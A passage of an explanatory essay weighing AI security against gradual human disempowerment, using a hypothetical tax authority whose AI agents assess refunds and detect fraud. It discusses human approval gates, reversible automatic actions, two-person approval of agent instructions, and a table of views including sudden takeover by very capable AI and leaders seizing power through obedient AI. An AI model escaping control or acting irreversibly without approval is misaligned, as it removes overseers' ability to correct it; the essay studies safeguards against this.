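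The teams would also disagree about secrecy. Publishing the rules that the agents use to detect fraud would help citizens challenge those rules, but it would also help fraudsters evade them. A parliamentary committee could read the rules in private, though citizens would then have to trust the committee.

Requiring human approval can also slow the response to an attack. If an intruder starts changing refund details at two in the morning, a security agent could block the changes in seconds, while an officer might need an hour to wake up and log in. It seems better to let the agent act alone only when the authority can undo the action than to always or never wait for a person. The agent could freeze refunds at once, since the authority can release them in the morning, but it should need a person's approval to cancel a refund or accuse a taxpayer of fraud.

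Fast automatic action can be dangerous even when no one attacks. Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a large sell order and the trading programs that reacted to it briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off US share prices. The indices fell and recovered in under half an hour. He uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because people had spent years handing trading to programs before anything so sudden happened. A five-second automatic halt in the futures market helped to end the fall. Machines had to trigger a pause that short, but a longer one could give people time to decide what to do next.

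### Measures that serve both

The tax authority could switch its agents off for one week a year and have officers do a sample of assessments themselves. The security team would learn whether the authority could keep working after an attack, and the officers would keep their skills. Moon and Boudreaux similarly advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge this requires. Refunds would be late that week, but that is a small drawback.

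The authority could also require two people to approve any change to the agents' instructions and keep a record of each change for Parliament to inspect. This would stop an intruder with one stolen account, or a minister acting alone, from quietly changing the instructions. The planted bills are also useful to both teams, because officers who overlook mistakes will also overlook sabotage.

A week of practice shows that officers can do the work, but it doesn't show that anyone has to listen to them. A government can keep sixty excellent tax officers as insurance against a power cut and never let them refuse anything. The officers would need a legal right to refuse, and concern about security gives nobody a reason to grant one.

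### Which should come first?

80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large in scale, solvable and neglected. Urgency and reversibility are also useful for comparing the two concerns here.

Urgency can mean how soon a harm arrives or how soon the chance to prevent it disappears. Security seems far more urgent in the first sense because attacks happen every day, but the loss of human relevance may be urgent in the second. The harm from dismissing tax officers might not arrive for twenty years, but if the last of them retires in eight, the easiest way to prevent it will disappear then. The chance to pass protective laws may also disappear early, if governments become less responsive to citizens once they no longer need them.

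Apart from leaked records, most breaches are easy to reverse. The authority can also reverse the loss of its officers, as long as enough remain to teach new ones. Either concern becomes much more serious if one believes its worst case is permanent.

Progress is easier on security than on preserving human relevance. Duvenaud, who worked on safety at Anthropic, says the question of how to align a whole civilisation is "way harder to make progress on" than ordinary research into loss of control. 80,000 Hours is unsure which measures would best address the loss of human relevance, or how likely that loss is.

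Neglectedness favors work on gradual disempowerment over ordinary safety research, though less clearly than people often suppose. Duvenaud thinks both are badly underfunded, gradual disempowerment relatively more so. But he concedes that much of what he wants amounts to better government and forecasting, and "no one's against better institutions". He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions with AI as a tool and on the assumption that AI will be able to do everything people do.

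These judgements can be combined in a calculation. Let p be the probability of a permanent loss and f the fraction of that probability that the next million pounds would remove. The money then lowers the probability of loss by p × f, and if the losses are equally bad, the larger reduction does more good. Suppose someone puts a sudden takeover at 5% and gradual disempowerment at 20%, and thinks the money would remove 0.2% of the first risk but only 0.02% of the second, because nobody knows how to spend it well there. Spending on security would then lower the probability of loss by 1 in 10,000, and spending on relevance by only 0.4 in 10,000, even though gradual disempowerment is four times as likely. If work on relevance is so neglected that the first million would remove 0.1% of the risk, the reduction is 2 in 10,000 and the money does more good there.

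The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree about which danger is more likely and still disagree about where to spend the money. People can also expect the same future but disagree about how good it would be. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, but says the figure would be only about 5–10% if he counted a world of flourishing competitors to humanity as a good outcome.

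| View | Main assumption | What comes first | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security first** | One breach by very capable AI could be final | Securing and controlling the most capable AI | Evidence that people can reliably contain such AI |
| **Lost relevance is deeper** | Institutions serve people because they need them | Laws and trained staff, while citizens still have leverage | States that go on serving people they clearly don't need |
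| **People will stay needed** | Organisations take decades to adapt | Defences against attack, and ordinary work on jobs and institutions | Self-improving AI that removes the limits on adoption |
| **A few people may take power** | AI will obey whoever controls it | Limits on who can instruct government AI | Leaders who lose control of AI along with everyone else |
| **A smaller role is acceptable** | Rule by good AI beats the alternatives | Ways to check that an AI is good before trusting it | Proof that nobody can check this well enough |

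The views overlap more on the next few years than the table suggests. Someone who expects people to stay needed would still want the tax authority to protect its keys, and someone who fears a coup would want two people to approve new instructions. The views differ most on whether to keep the sixty officers. If adaptation takes decades and people remain useful throughout, the authority can let some of them go and hire again later. If lost relevance is the deeper danger, keeping the officers on salary is the cheapest protection the authority will ever have. Someone content with a smaller human role would keep them only until the agents had earned enough trust. This again raises the problem of who would be qualified to judge whether the agents deserved that trust once the officers had gone.
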